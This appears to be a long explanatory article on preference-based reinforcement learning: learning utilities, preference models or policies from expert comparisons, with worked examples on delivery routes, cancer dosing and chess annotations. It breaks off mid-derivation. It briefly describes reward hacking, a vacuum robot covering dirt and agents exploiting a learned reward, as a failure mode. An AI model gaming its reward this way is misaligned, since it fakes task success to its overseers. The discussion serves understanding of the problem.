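# Learning a utility function, a preference relation or a policy from comparisons

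## How can an agent learn from comparisons instead of rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent still uses trial and error but learns from comparisons instead of rewards. An expert (a person or, in many experiments, a program standing in for one) says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and the agent works out how to act from many such answers. Researchers developed the idea around 2010 on games, robots and simulated medical treatment. Its best-known use today is in language models, where reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the same kind of data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this has become the predominant method for aligning language models.

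### A decision process without its reward

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent in each state, and transition probabilities δ(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less.

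For a delivery van, the states might be road junctions and the actions the possible turns, with traffic making the transitions uncertain. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from the depot to the customer produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ). If rewards exist, the agent's job is to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

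Now take the reward function away. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this stripped-down process and let the agent watch an expert demonstrate the task instead. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, filled the gap with comparisons. In their version the agent sees N answers, each of the form τ₁ ≻ τ₂, meaning that the expert preferred τ₁ to τ₂. Behind the answers lies a probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the chance that the expert picks τ₁ when looking at that pair. It is a probability because experts make mistakes, and the same person may answer the same question differently a day later. The agent never observes ρ itself, only a sample of answers. (The discount factor stays in the definition, although without rewards there is nothing yet for it to discount.)

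Success needs a new definition too. Any policy gives each trajectory a probability, which is the chance of the starting state multiplied by the chance of every action and every transition along the way:

Pr_π(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) δ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Wirth and colleagues define a policy as satisfying the answer τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it makes τ₁ more probable than τ₂. They add that this is usually not enough, since the difference can be vanishingly small, and that a noisy expert's answers can contradict each other, in which case no policy satisfies them all. The realistic aim is to agree with the answers as well as possible, and methods differ in how they define that.

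Demonstrations would avoid some of this trouble, but they have limits too. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. An agent that learns only from demonstrations also cannot get feedback on new behaviour it tries, so it cannot improve on its teacher. With comparisons, the agent can keep producing new trajectories for the expert to judge.

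### Why do without numbers?

A reward function is compact and easy to reuse, and there is little reason to give it up when the environment supplies one naturally, such as the distance a walking robot has covered. Difficulties arise when someone has to design one, and Wirth and colleagues list four.

One problem with numerical rewards is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may simply cover the dirt up. Reward shaping is also difficult, because the same numbers have to define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and designers find it hard to balance the two. Events that must never happen seem to need an infinitely negative reward, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick a finite one. Finally, a task with several objectives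 requires weighting them against each other, and often nobody knows the right weights, so designers try different settings and see what behaviour results.

A cancer-treatment simulation by Zhao and colleagues (2009), published in *Statistics in Medicine*, needed both a finite penalty and an exchange rate. The simulated patients received chemotherapy once a month for six months, at a dose between 0 and 1. A higher dose shrank the tumour but raised toxicity, and both tumour size and toxicity raised the risk of death. To train a dosing policy, the researchers built rewards from five integers: 15, 5, 0, −5 and −60. The reward for curing a patient was 15. They set the reward for a patient's death at −60 because overall survival is the main endpoint in most phase III trials.

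That is a good reason for a large penalty, but not for 60 in particular. Leaving the smaller terms aside, these numbers make one death as bad as four cures are good, so the best policy would accept one extra death in a hundred patients for five extra cures. Some doctors might agree with that trade, but nobody asked them in those terms, and a different penalty would have set a different rate. Setting the reward for death to minus infinity would not have helped, because every treatment in this simulation carries some risk of death. Every policy would then have had an expected reward of minus infinity, and the agent could not have told a careful policy from a reckless one.

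In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) called the −60 "a rather arbitrary number" and used it as their main example against numerical rewards. They also report that Zhao and colleagues, who chose the number, had noticed how strongly such values influence the results. Zhao and colleagues claimed less in their own discussion, where they called the choice of reward function crucial but the effect of changing these particular numbers unclear. Either way, they did not know how much their treatment policy depended on a number they had made up.

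Comparisons are often available where such figures are not. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that in football a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Chess databases hold many games in which annotators have marked moves on a scale from blunder to excellent, and positions from "equal" to "decisive advantage". The marks put positions in order without giving either player's percentage chance of winning. People can usually say which of two paragraphs of text they like better, though few could give either a meaningful score. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than scores, at least in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over an average question.

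Learning from comparisons solves only part of the original problem. Wirth and colleagues describe preference feedback as free of arbitrary reward choices, shaping and predefined trade-offs, which seems fair for the feedback but too generous for the whole system. An agent that turns the comparisons into a numerical reward and maximises it can hack that reward, just as the vacuum cleaner hacked the one its designer wrote. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons during training partly to stop their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The expert also still makes a trade-off whenever the faster of two routes is the rougher, but no longer has to specify in advance, as a number, how much roughness a given gain in speed is worth in cases that have not yet come up.

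### Better, equally good, or not comparable

Asking which of two options is better can have more than two answers. These can be distinguished using a weaker relation, "at least as good as", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the usual starting point in the logic of preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues apply it to trajectories. For any pair, we can ask whether the first is at least as good as the second, and whether the second is at least as good as the first. The two answers together determine how the trajectories compare.

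| Is τ₁ at least as good as τ₂? | Is τ₂ at least as good as τ₁? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for τ₁ |
| no | yes | strict preference for τ₂ |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | incomparability |

Fürnkranz and colleagues used these definitions to redo the cancer simulation without its rewards. A course of treatment that the patient survives is better than a fatal one, and two fatal courses are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one course is at least as good as the other only if its peak toxicity and its final tumour size are both no higher. A course with less toxicity but a larger tumour is therefore incomparable with one that has more toxicity but a smaller tumour, so nobody has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. However, many pairs then yield no training data. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death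 rate than four fixed doses and a random one. They did not compare it with a policy trained on the original rewards, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn without the −60 but not whether it does better that way.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the expert states no preference. Slightly improving one option tells them apart. Suppose the expert states no preference between a fast, jolting route and a slow, smooth one. If the two are equally good, the expert should prefer the fast route once it is made slightly smoother. If the expert cannot weigh speed against smoothness at all, they will probably still state no preference after the change.

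Much of the literature blurs the distinction between indifference and incomparability. Wirth and colleagues define indifference as the absence of a strict preference either way, which includes incomparable pairs. They then describe a common simplification, the strict-preference assumption, that exactly one of τ₁ ≻ τ₂ and τ₂ ≻ τ₁ holds for every pair, so that ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 − ρ(τ₂ ≻ τ₁). This rules out both indifference and incomparability. They say that it also yields a total order, a single ranking of all trajectories, but a total order also requires transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. Someone who instead prefers z to x can answer every comparison, but their answers don't form a ranking.

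The choice of label affects what the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues let raters prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. They recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that raters could not compare. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which questions to put to the expert, calls the half-and-half label "incomparable". An agent that trains on this label learns to treat the two options as equal, even if the rater meant "I can't say".

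### A model of noisy answers

The probability ρ could in principle be anything. To learn from a modest number of answers, most methods assume a particular shape for it, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every option has a utility, a numerical score that is higher for options the expert likes more, and that the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

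P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If U(τ₁) exceeds U(τ₂) by 0.5, the probability that the expert prefers τ₁ is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if the difference is very large, the expert is nearly certain to prefer the option with higher utility. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

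The formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing, and comparisons can never reveal an absolute level. Noise in the expert's choices is informative. If an expert picks τ₁ 62 times out of 100, the agent can learn something about how much better τ₁ is, which it could not learn from a single answer.

The model makes strong assumptions. It gives every pair a probability, so it can't represent incomparability. It also assumes that people make mistakes only when the options are close in utility, whereas they sometimes press the wrong button when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in utility. The model also requires a choice about how to define a trajectory's utility. Christiano and colleagues add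 up a learned reward over the steps of the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) compares this with an alternative based on regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. The same answers can imply different utilities under the two definitions.

### Four delivery routes

A small example shows why the choice of method matters. A delivery van can take four routes to the same customer. Each route is a trajectory scored on speed and smoothness, and higher is better for both.

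| Route | Speed | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

The expert has answered that C is better than A, even though C is slower, and that A is better than B, even though A is rougher. We assume for now that both answers are free of error. If the expert's preferences are transitive, the expert also prefers C to B, which is unsurprising because C is just as smooth as B and faster.

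No one has asked the expert about D, the fastest and roughest route. The two answers might still help the agent judge D, because they show something of how this expert weighs speed against smoothness, but only if the agent applies that to D. Whether it does so depends on what it is trying to learn. It could learn to score every route, learn to predict which of two routes the expert would prefer, or directly learn a way of driving that fits the answers.

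## What are the three things a method can learn from comparisons?

Wirth and colleagues found three options when they sorted the methods published up to 2017. A method can learn a utility function, which scores every route; a preference model, which predicts which of two routes the expert would prefer; or a policy, which is a way of driving fitted to the expert's answers. All three end with a policy, because the agent needs one to act, but they differ in what the comparisons train and how much work is left afterwards.

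### The division of 2017

A utility function gives a number to one option at a time. For the van, two points per unit of speed and three per unit of smoothness would give C 10, A 9 and B 8, which agrees with both of the expert's answers. (Other weights would agree with them too.) The same weights give D 8, although nobody has asked the expert about D. But scores alone don't tell the van where to turn. The agent still has to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest expected utility:

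π* = argmax_π E[U(τ)], where τ comes from following π

This is the usual reinforcement learning problem with U in place of the missing reward, so an existing algorithm can often solve it. Wirth and colleagues avoid calling U a reward because U can change whenever the expert answers another question, and they use "reward function" only for a function that is fixed.

A preference model takes two options and predicts which one the expert prefers, without scoring either alone. In the methods that Wirth and colleagues put in this class, the options are two actions in the same state, such as turning left or going straight at a junction. To turn these predictions into a policy, the agent counts each one as a vote and takes the action with the most votes.

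Methods that learn a policy use the comparisons to judge policies directly, without this intermediate step. They start with a family of policies described by adjustable numbers, called parameters, and compare the policies in it. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) estimate how probable each policy is given the answers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013) rank candidate policies by how often the expert prefers their trajectories. The agent then uses the most probable or highest-ranked policy.

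| What the method learns | Comparisons it starts from | What comes out of the learning | Step that remains | Rows in the 2017 summary table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | trajectories (8 rows) or states (3 rows) | a number for a trajectory, a state or an action | find the policy with the highest expected utility | 11 |
| Preference model | actions (1 row) or trajectories (1 row) | a prediction for each pair of actions in a state | choose the action that wins the most votes | 2 |
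| Policy | trajectories (2 rows) | a probability or rank for each candidate policy | take the top candidate | 2 |

The last column comes from the table in which Wirth and colleagues summarise the field. That table has 15 rows, some of which cover two papers by the same group. By 2017, most of the work was already on learning a utility function. Counting papers instead of rows gives a similar result, with 15 of the 21 papers in this class.

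Wirth and colleagues call utility functions and preference models surrogates, because the agent uses them in place of the expert while it works out a policy. A surrogate extends the expert's answers to behaviour that the expert has never seen, but its mistakes carry over into the policy. Wirth and colleagues also point out that nobody knows, in general, how a utility function's agreement with the answers relates to the policy's. A utility function agrees with τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it scores τ₁ higher, but a policy agrees only if it makes τ₁ more probable, which may be impossible in the environment.

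### What moved between 2013 and 2017

The three classes replaced an earlier scheme with two. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A preliminary survey*, started from the problem that the expert compares trajectories, but the agent has to choose between policies, each of which can produce many trajectories. What they called value-based methods address this by giving each policy a number. Relational methods define when one policy is better than another without giving either a number.

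It is hard to define when one policy is better than another using only preferences between trajectories. Under the strictest definition that Wirth and Fürnkranz consider, one policy is better than another only if every trajectory it can produce is preferred to every trajectory the other can produce. If all policies give every action some chance, no policy is better than any other under this definition. A looser definition requires only that the first policy be more likely to produce the preferred trajectory. Far more pairs of policies can be compared this way, but the resulting preferences need not be transitive, so there may be no best policy.

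The 2013 survey covered five methods, three value-based and two relational. The value-based methods were preference-based policy iteration (Fürnkranz and colleagues), a variant that reuses each comparison in several states, and preference-based policy learning (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011). The relational methods were those of Busa-Fekete and Wilson. The 2017 survey includes all five, each under a new heading.

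| Method | Class in 2013 | Class in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy iteration | value-based | preference model |
| The variant that reuses comparisons | value-based | preference model |
| Akrour's preference-based policy learning | value-based | utility function |
| Busa-Fekete's ranking of policies | relational | policy |
| Wilson's probabilities for policies | relational | policy |

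The algorithms had not changed. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz described preference-based policy iteration with a "relative" utility U(s, a, a′), which is 1 if action a has a higher value than a′ in state s and 0 otherwise. In 2017, the same function appears as C(a ≻ a′ | s), a classifier that predicts which of two actions is preferred. The function can't score an action without another to compare it with, so "preference model" seems the better description.

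The word "relational" is more likely to mislead. The relational methods of 2013 became policy learning in 2017, though a reader might expect them to have become preference models, since a preference model predicts a preference relation. The relation of 2013 held between whole policies, whereas the preference models of 2017 compare actions. The old label also fitted Wilson's method badly, because that method gives every policy a probability rather than comparing policies in pairs.

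Wirth and Fürnkranz had already hinted at the later reading when they compared their classes with two ways of learning from demonstrations. They matched learning a utility with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function behind an expert's behaviour, and the relational methods with apprenticeship learning, which tries to recover the expert's policy. The match is loose because, as they acknowledge, apprenticeship learning usually infers a reward on the way to the policy.

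### What a method learns and where it searches

Akrour's method, preference-based policy learning, shows why the three categories are hard to separate. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it as a preference-based variant of policy search that learns to rank policies. The 2017 survey, which Akrour co-authored, lists it under utility functions in its summary table but under direct policy search in its discussion of optimisation.

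These descriptions are compatible because they refer to different steps. The expert compares trajectories, and the method fits a utility function that scores the preferred ones higher. An evolutionary algorithm then randomly changes the parameters of a policy, tests the resulting policies, and keeps those with the highest utility plus a bonus for behaving differently from earlier ones. The method therefore learns a utility function from the comparisons and uses it to search through policies. The three classes of 2017 concern only what a method learns, which is a separate choice from where it searches.

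Busa-Fekete's method also searches through policy parameters, using the same evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, as a later method by Akrour and colleagues (2014) that learns a utility function. But when Busa-Fekete's search produces a new candidate policy, the expert has to compare its trajectories with those of its rivals, and answers about other policies don't help. With a utility function, the agent can score the new candidate's trajectories itself.

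Utility learning also does not require searching through policy parameters. Christiano and colleagues passed their learned utility to standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which improve a policy by estimating future utility. Zucker and colleagues (2010), working on robots that walk over rough ground, gave theirs to a planner, which works out a sequence of actions from a known model of the environment.

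The categories still overlap somewhat even if we classify methods only by what the comparisons train. A preference model ultimately produces a count of votes for each action, which looks a lot like a utility. When discussing optimisation, Wirth and colleagues themselves include preference-based policy iteration in a list of methods that "assume a utility function". But the count depends on which other actions are available. Removing one action can change the counts of the others, whereas their utilities would stay the same.

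Wilson's method learns something close to a utility. It assumes that the expert tends to prefer whichever trajectory is more like those of the ideal policy, so every candidate policy implies a score for any trajectory, based on how close it is to what that policy would do. I'd still call this learning a policy, because the method uses the comparisons to learn probabilities for policies and there is no separate utility to maximise afterwards.

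### Rankings as a middle course

Fürnkranz and colleagues rank actions as a middle ground between two older approaches in reinforcement learning, which learn either a numerical value for every action or only which action is best. They argue that numerical values are more than the agent needs, because it can choose the best action without knowing how much better it is than the others. In a game, a short look ahead may show that one move is probably better than another long before anyone can say how much better. Knowing only the best action is too little, because the agent can't tell which alternatives come close and so has no guidance on what else to try.

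Learning an ordering of actions also makes better use of the evidence. The preference-based algorithm is adapted from one by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), which runs simulations from a state and records a training example only if one action comes out significantly better than all the others. Suppose that at a junction, turning left and going straight on are equally good, and turning right is clearly worse. The original algorithm records nothing, because no single action is best. The preference-based version records that left is better than right and that straight on is better than right.

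The middle option also has drawbacks. Fürnkranz and colleagues train one classifier for every pair of actions, which means 45 classifiers for ten actions and 4,950 for a hundred, and they advise against this technique when there are very many actions. They also had no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which ordinary reinforcement learning uses to compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. With numerical values, what the agent learns about one state improves its estimates for the states that lead to it. Orderings don't combine in this way, and Fürnkranz and colleagues called an equivalent equation the "key missing link" for a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values.

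They believed that an agent loses little by having a ranking instead of expected utilities, but said this still needed proper evaluation. Their argument is stronger against a policy that outputs only one action than against policies in general, because a policy that gives 60% to one action, 35% to another and 5% to a third can also show which alternatives are promising.

### Did the division last?

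Later surveys mostly continued to cover utility functions but gave little space to preference models. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build on the 2017 framework and name all three options, but they survey only policies and utility functions and give preference models a single sentence. In their conclusion, they favour utility functions, especially non-linear ones such as neural networks, as the way to handle more complex tasks.

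Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues present *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) as the continuation of the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, but they divide methods by whether they rely on a utility. This groups preference models with direct policy learning, whereas Wirth and colleagues grouped them with utility functions, as surrogates. Both groupings are reasonable. A preference model is like a utility function because the agent must still derive a policy from it, but it is also like direct policy learning because it never scores an option on its own.

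Kaufmann and colleagues also say that the 2017 survey mainly covers methods that learn policies without deriving a reward model, which is hard to reconcile with 11 of the 15 rows listing methods that learn a utility function. The claim could be right if a reward model has to score single steps, as a reward function does. At most six of the 11 rows would then have one, because the other five score only whole trajectories or the long-term prospects of a state. But most readers would take the claim to mean that direct policy learning dominated the field in 2017, which is false.

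The field's name, "preference-based reinforcement learning", has become ambiguous. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues (2020) use it only for learning a policy directly from preferences. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on training agents from live human feedback, instead uses it for learning a reward model from comparisons and then training a policy with that model.

Work on language models makes a similar two-way split. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) separates methods that first learn a reward function from those that train the model on preferences without one, such as direct preference optimization.

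## Should people compare actions, states, trajectories or whole policies?

In the delivery example, the expert compared complete routes. The expert could instead say which way to turn at a junction, which of two junctions is the better place to be, or which of two ways of driving is better overall. The choice matters because if the expert doesn't connect each decision with its eventual consequences when answering, the algorithm has to do it afterwards.

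| The expert compares | The expert must know | The algorithm must still work out | Suits learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| two actions in one state | where each action leads in the long run | what to do in states nobody asked about | a preference model |
| two states | how good the future is from each state | which actions lead to the better states | a utility function |
| two trajectories | which finished piece of behaviour is better | which states or actions made the difference | any of the three, most often a utility function |
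| two policies, through sampled trajectories | which trajectory is better in each pair | how often each policy wins, and what other policies to try | a policy |

### What the expert has to know

Action comparisons make the policy easy to derive, because the agent can take the action that the expert prefers in each state. If the expert's answers take full account of the consequences, this is already the best long-term behaviour, and the agent only has to extend the answers to states the expert has not seen. But the expert needs a lot of foresight, because judging that turning left is better than going straight on requires picturing the rest of the journey both ways.

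Fürnkranz and colleagues reduce this burden with an algorithm that simulates each action in turn, follows a given policy from there, and compares the resulting trajectories. Because chance affects each run, it can repeat the runs and use a statistical test to decide whether one action leads to the preferred trajectory significantly more often. The algorithm requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

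With state comparisons, the expert no longer has to think about individual actions, and one answer can relate distant parts of the state space. The expert still has to judge what is likely to happen from each state, and the answer does not tell the agent how to reach the better one. For that, the agent needs a model of the transition probabilities δ(s′ | s, a). It can then choose the action with the highest expected utility:

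a* = argmax_a Σ_s′ δ(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

Suppose one turn is equally likely to lead to a junction with utility 10 or one with utility 2, while another turn always leads to a junction with utility 7. The agent should take the second turn, since 7 is more than the first turn's average of 6. The agent could not work this out from the order of the three junctions alone, so state comparisons suit methods that learn a utility.

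Wirth and colleagues consider trajectories the easiest to judge, because the expert can look at what happened instead of predicting it. For example, anyone can see that one robot arm jerked towards its target while another moved in a straight line. Trajectory comparisons are also the most common kind in their 2017 survey.

People can't inspect a whole policy directly, so Busa-Fekete's method ranks policies by how often their trajectories win. Comparing two policies therefore takes many comparisons of trajectories. If one policy wins 62 of 100 comparisons with another, its estimated chance of winning is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.05.

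### Good now or good in the end

Suppose the van reaches a junction where it can turn left onto an empty main road or right into a slow side street. Further on, the main road ends at a closed bridge, so a van that turns left has to come back. An expert judging the next minute of driving prefers left, but an expert judging the whole delivery prefers right.

An agent that makes a delivery by following the expert's preferred action at every junction will do well only if the expert judged each action by its effect on the whole delivery. Wirth and colleagues cite two studies of people advising a learning agent, by Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) and by Knox and Stone (2012). Both found that feedback about an action's immediate quality was difficult to use.

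An action comparison applies to only one state. The agent may know that left is better at this junction and that some later turn is worse than its alternative, but not whether the gain now outweighs the loss later, because the expert never compared the two. Short-term comparisons of states have a similar limit, since the agent can't learn from them whether to visit an excellent state once or a fairly good one many times. Zucker and colleagues, who used such comparisons for their walking robots, fitted an approximate reward and added it up along the path. This gives an answer, but the fitted numbers, not the expert, determine how many visits to the fairly good state match one visit to the excellent one.

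Even a long-term judgement depends on what the agent will do next. A narrow lane might save ten minutes for a driver who takes an awkward exit at the end, but waste twenty for one who misses it. An expert imagining a perfect driver would recommend the lane, but one who has watched the actual driver miss the exit would not. The simulated comparisons of Fürnkranz and colleagues assume that the agent continues with its current policy. This makes the comparisons' meaning clear, but they can go out of date as the policy improves. Their algorithm starts a new set in each round.

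### Which decision made the difference?

Suppose an expert prefers one of two routes that share ten turns and differ in two. Either of the differing turns could be the reason, or both. The preferred route might even contain the worse turn at one junction, if a better turn at the other made up for it. Working out which states or actions in a trajectory led the expert to prefer it is called the credit-assignment problem.

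A preference between two complete trajectories does not carry over to parts of them because, as Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 survey explains, nobody knows how much the missing steps contributed to the judgement. The agent also gets no feedback until a trajectory is finished. With long-term comparisons of actions or states, by contrast, the expert has already done the credit assignment.

Some methods score each trajectory as a whole, while others divide the score among its steps. Dividing the score works only if the expert judges by things the agent can also observe. Suppose the agent drives a van, and the expert dislikes a certain street only when school is ending. If the agent has no clock, the street looks the same to it at noon as at three o'clock, when school ends, so no single score for the street can reproduce the expert's preferences.

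### Rewriting actions and states as trajectories

Wirth and colleagues show that comparisons of actions and states can be written as comparisons of trajectories. Preferring action a₁ to a₂ in state s becomes a preference between two trajectories of a single step:

(s, a₁) ≻ (s, a₂)

State comparisons are harder to rewrite, because a state on its own doesn't specify an action. The surveys of 2013 and 2017 fill the gap differently. If the expert prefers state s₁ to s₂, they give:

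2013: (s₁, a₁) ≻ (s₂, a₂) for every action a₁ in s₁ and every action a₂ in s₂

2017: (s₁, π*(s₁)) ≻ (s₂, a₂) for every action a₂ in s₂

Here π* is the optimal policy, so π*(s₁) is the best action in s₁. Suppose an expert prefers a winning chess position to an equal one. Under the 2013 rule, even throwing away the queen in the winning position is better than the best move in the equal one. That is reasonable if the expert only meant that the first position is better at this moment, but it is wrong as a long-term judgement. The 2017 rule avoids this problem by assuming good play from the winning position. However, the agent can't use this rule to rewrite its data in advance, because the optimal policy is what the agent is trying to find.

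The single-step form also leaves out the consequences that a long-term answer depends on. Suppose the expert prefers the side street because the bridge is closed. If an algorithm treats this as an ordinary comparison of two very short trajectories, it will learn that turning into the side street is good in itself. If it then adds up such scores along a route, it may count the same eventual benefit at several junctions. The rewriting is therefore safe only if the algorithm also knows what later behaviour the expert had in mind.

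### Trajectories that start in different places

Suppose one van starts two kilometres from the customer and arrives in five minutes, while another starts twenty kilometres away and arrives in twenty-five. The expert may prefer the five-minute trajectory even if the second driver drove better. An algorithm that credits the first driver with the whole difference is partly rewarding them for starting closer.

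Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips that began in different states. Wirth and colleagues included this work in their 2017 survey, although they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues' method attributes the whole preference to the states and actions in the clips. If a rater prefers a clip because the robot was already upright when it began, the method learns that being upright is good. This is useful, but it doesn't separate what the agent achieved from the situation in which it started.

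Comparing states avoids the difficulty because the difference between two situations is what the method is meant to learn. For trajectories, Wirth and colleagues suggest using the advantage, a reinforcement learning measure that allows for the expected value of the starting state. If a typical driver would need four minutes from the nearer start and thirty from the farther one, the first van was a minute slow and the second was five minutes fast, so the second did better by this measure. But the agent would need an estimate of the expected value of each start, which depends on the utility it is still learning, and the expert would have to judge the trajectories in the same way.

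The 2013 survey adds a single imaginary state before all the real starting states, with a random transition to one of them. Every trajectory then formally begins in the same state, but a preference may still reflect the random transition rather than the policy. Most methods instead start both trajectories in the same real state. This is easy in a simulator, but two real patients never begin treatment in exactly the same condition.

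### Learning chess from annotators' marks

Chess is unusually well suited to state comparisons because its rules provide a perfect transition model and strong players, many of them grandmasters, have already published judgements of many positions. Wirth and Fürnkranz began using these judgements to train a chess program in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012). Their database held more than five million games, of which 86,767 had annotations.

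Chess annotators have six marks for moves and seven for positions, plus one for unclear positions. A move's mark doesn't show how good the resulting position is. A very good move may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat and still leave the player in a bad position. A move that misses a checkmate is bad, but the player may still be winning afterwards. Wirth and Fürnkranz therefore compared two moves only if they were available in the same position.

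The 2012 study used only the marks for moves. In one game, for example, the annotator considered three replies for Black: a dubious pawn move, a poor queen capture and a very poor knight capture. This gives three comparisons, because the pawn move is better than either capture and the queen capture is better than the knight capture. To turn comparisons of moves into comparisons of positions, the researchers played each move and any continuation the annotator had suggested. They then searched ahead for a quiet position, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading. The whole database yielded 190,143 usable comparisons.

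The researchers used these to set the weights in Cuckoo, an open-source chess program. Cuckoo evaluates a position p by adding up features φ, such as the difference in material (the total value of each side's pieces) and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight w:

U(p) = w₁φ₁(p) + w₂φ₂(p) + … + wₙφₙ(p)

If the annotator prefers position p₁ to p₂, then U(p₁) − U(p₂) should be greater than zero. Suppose the only differences are that p₁ has one more point of material and half a point less king safety. If the weight of material is set at 1, the weight of king safety must be less than 2. Every comparison restricts the weights in this way, and a ranking support vector machine fits the weights to the comparisons as well as possible. Wirth and colleagues count 15 features, although the 2012 paper and a later summary both list 16. The difference may arise because the 2012 paper reports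 its weights relative to that of material, which leaves 15.

The learned weights made Cuckoo play much better than random weights did, but much worse than its original, hand-tuned ones. The original program had an Elo rating of 2966 and the random one 2332, while the learned versions were rated between about 2520 and 2640. At best, learning closed just under half of the gap, and the original would be expected to score about 87% against the strongest learned version. Accuracy in predicting the annotators' preferences was a poor guide to playing strength, since the original weights predicted 66.2% of pairs correctly and the learned ones 65.1%.

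In the full study, summarised in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014), Wirth and Fürnkranz added the marks for positions. They compared positions only within the same game, partly because one annotator may call an advantage decisive when another would call it moderate. This produced 5.05 million comparisons of positions, and programs trained on them played much better than programs trained on comparisons of moves. The result doesn't show that a state comparison is worth more than an action comparison, since even the smallest set of position comparisons, with half a million, was larger than the largest set of move comparisons. However, neither using more than a tenth of the games nor adding the move comparisons to the position comparisons made much difference.

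The learned programs undervalued material. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that this was because annotators mark only positions they find interesting and rarely note the obvious, such as that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is in trouble. To test the idea, they took positions that were already lost, removed another piece from the losing side, and labelled the result as worse still. These artificial comparisons improved play at every size of training set, although the benefit levelled off once the programs had a quarter of the data. Adding positions in which a player had resigned brought no further improvement.

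Wirth and colleagues report that the best results required 2.12 million comparisons. This figure probably refers to the run on a quarter of the games, which used about 1.26 million comparisons from annotators and 0.85 million artificial ones. They say the results approached the performance of a near-optimal handcrafted function. In *On Learning From Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2015) say that their learned functions "did not quite reach" the original. How much worse they were is unclear, because the published ratings of the improved programs come from a separate pool of players and can't be compared with the original's. Wirth and Fürnkranz concluded that a program should combine annotations with other forms of learning, such as playing against itself.

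## How is a utility function inferred from comparisons?

Most methods that learn a utility function repeat the same steps. The agent runs its current policy to produce some trajectories, picks two of them and asks the expert which is better. It then fits a utility function to all the answers so far and looks for a policy with a higher expected utility, which it uses to produce the next trajectories.

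In some methods, the agent asks all its questions at the start instead. But comparisons between bad drivers reveal little about what separates a good driver from a very good one, so the utility may be badly wrong for the driving that the agent ends up doing. If the agent keeps asking questions as it learns, the expert sees that driving and can correct the utility. Designers can also choose how often the agent asks. Running a policy in a simulator usually costs much less than the expert's time, so the agent may try dozens of policies between questions.

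### Turning answers into weights

The most common choice in the methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed in 2017 was a linear utility. Like Cuckoo's evaluation of a chess position, it is a weighted sum of features. For the van, the features are speed and smoothness:

U(τ) = θ₁ × speed(τ) + θ₂ × smoothness(τ)

The features are known, and the method has to learn the weights θ₁ and θ₂. If the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the utility difference d = U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) should be positive. Because the utility is linear, d depends only on how the two routes differ:

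d = θ₁ × (difference in speed) + θ₂ × (difference in smoothness)

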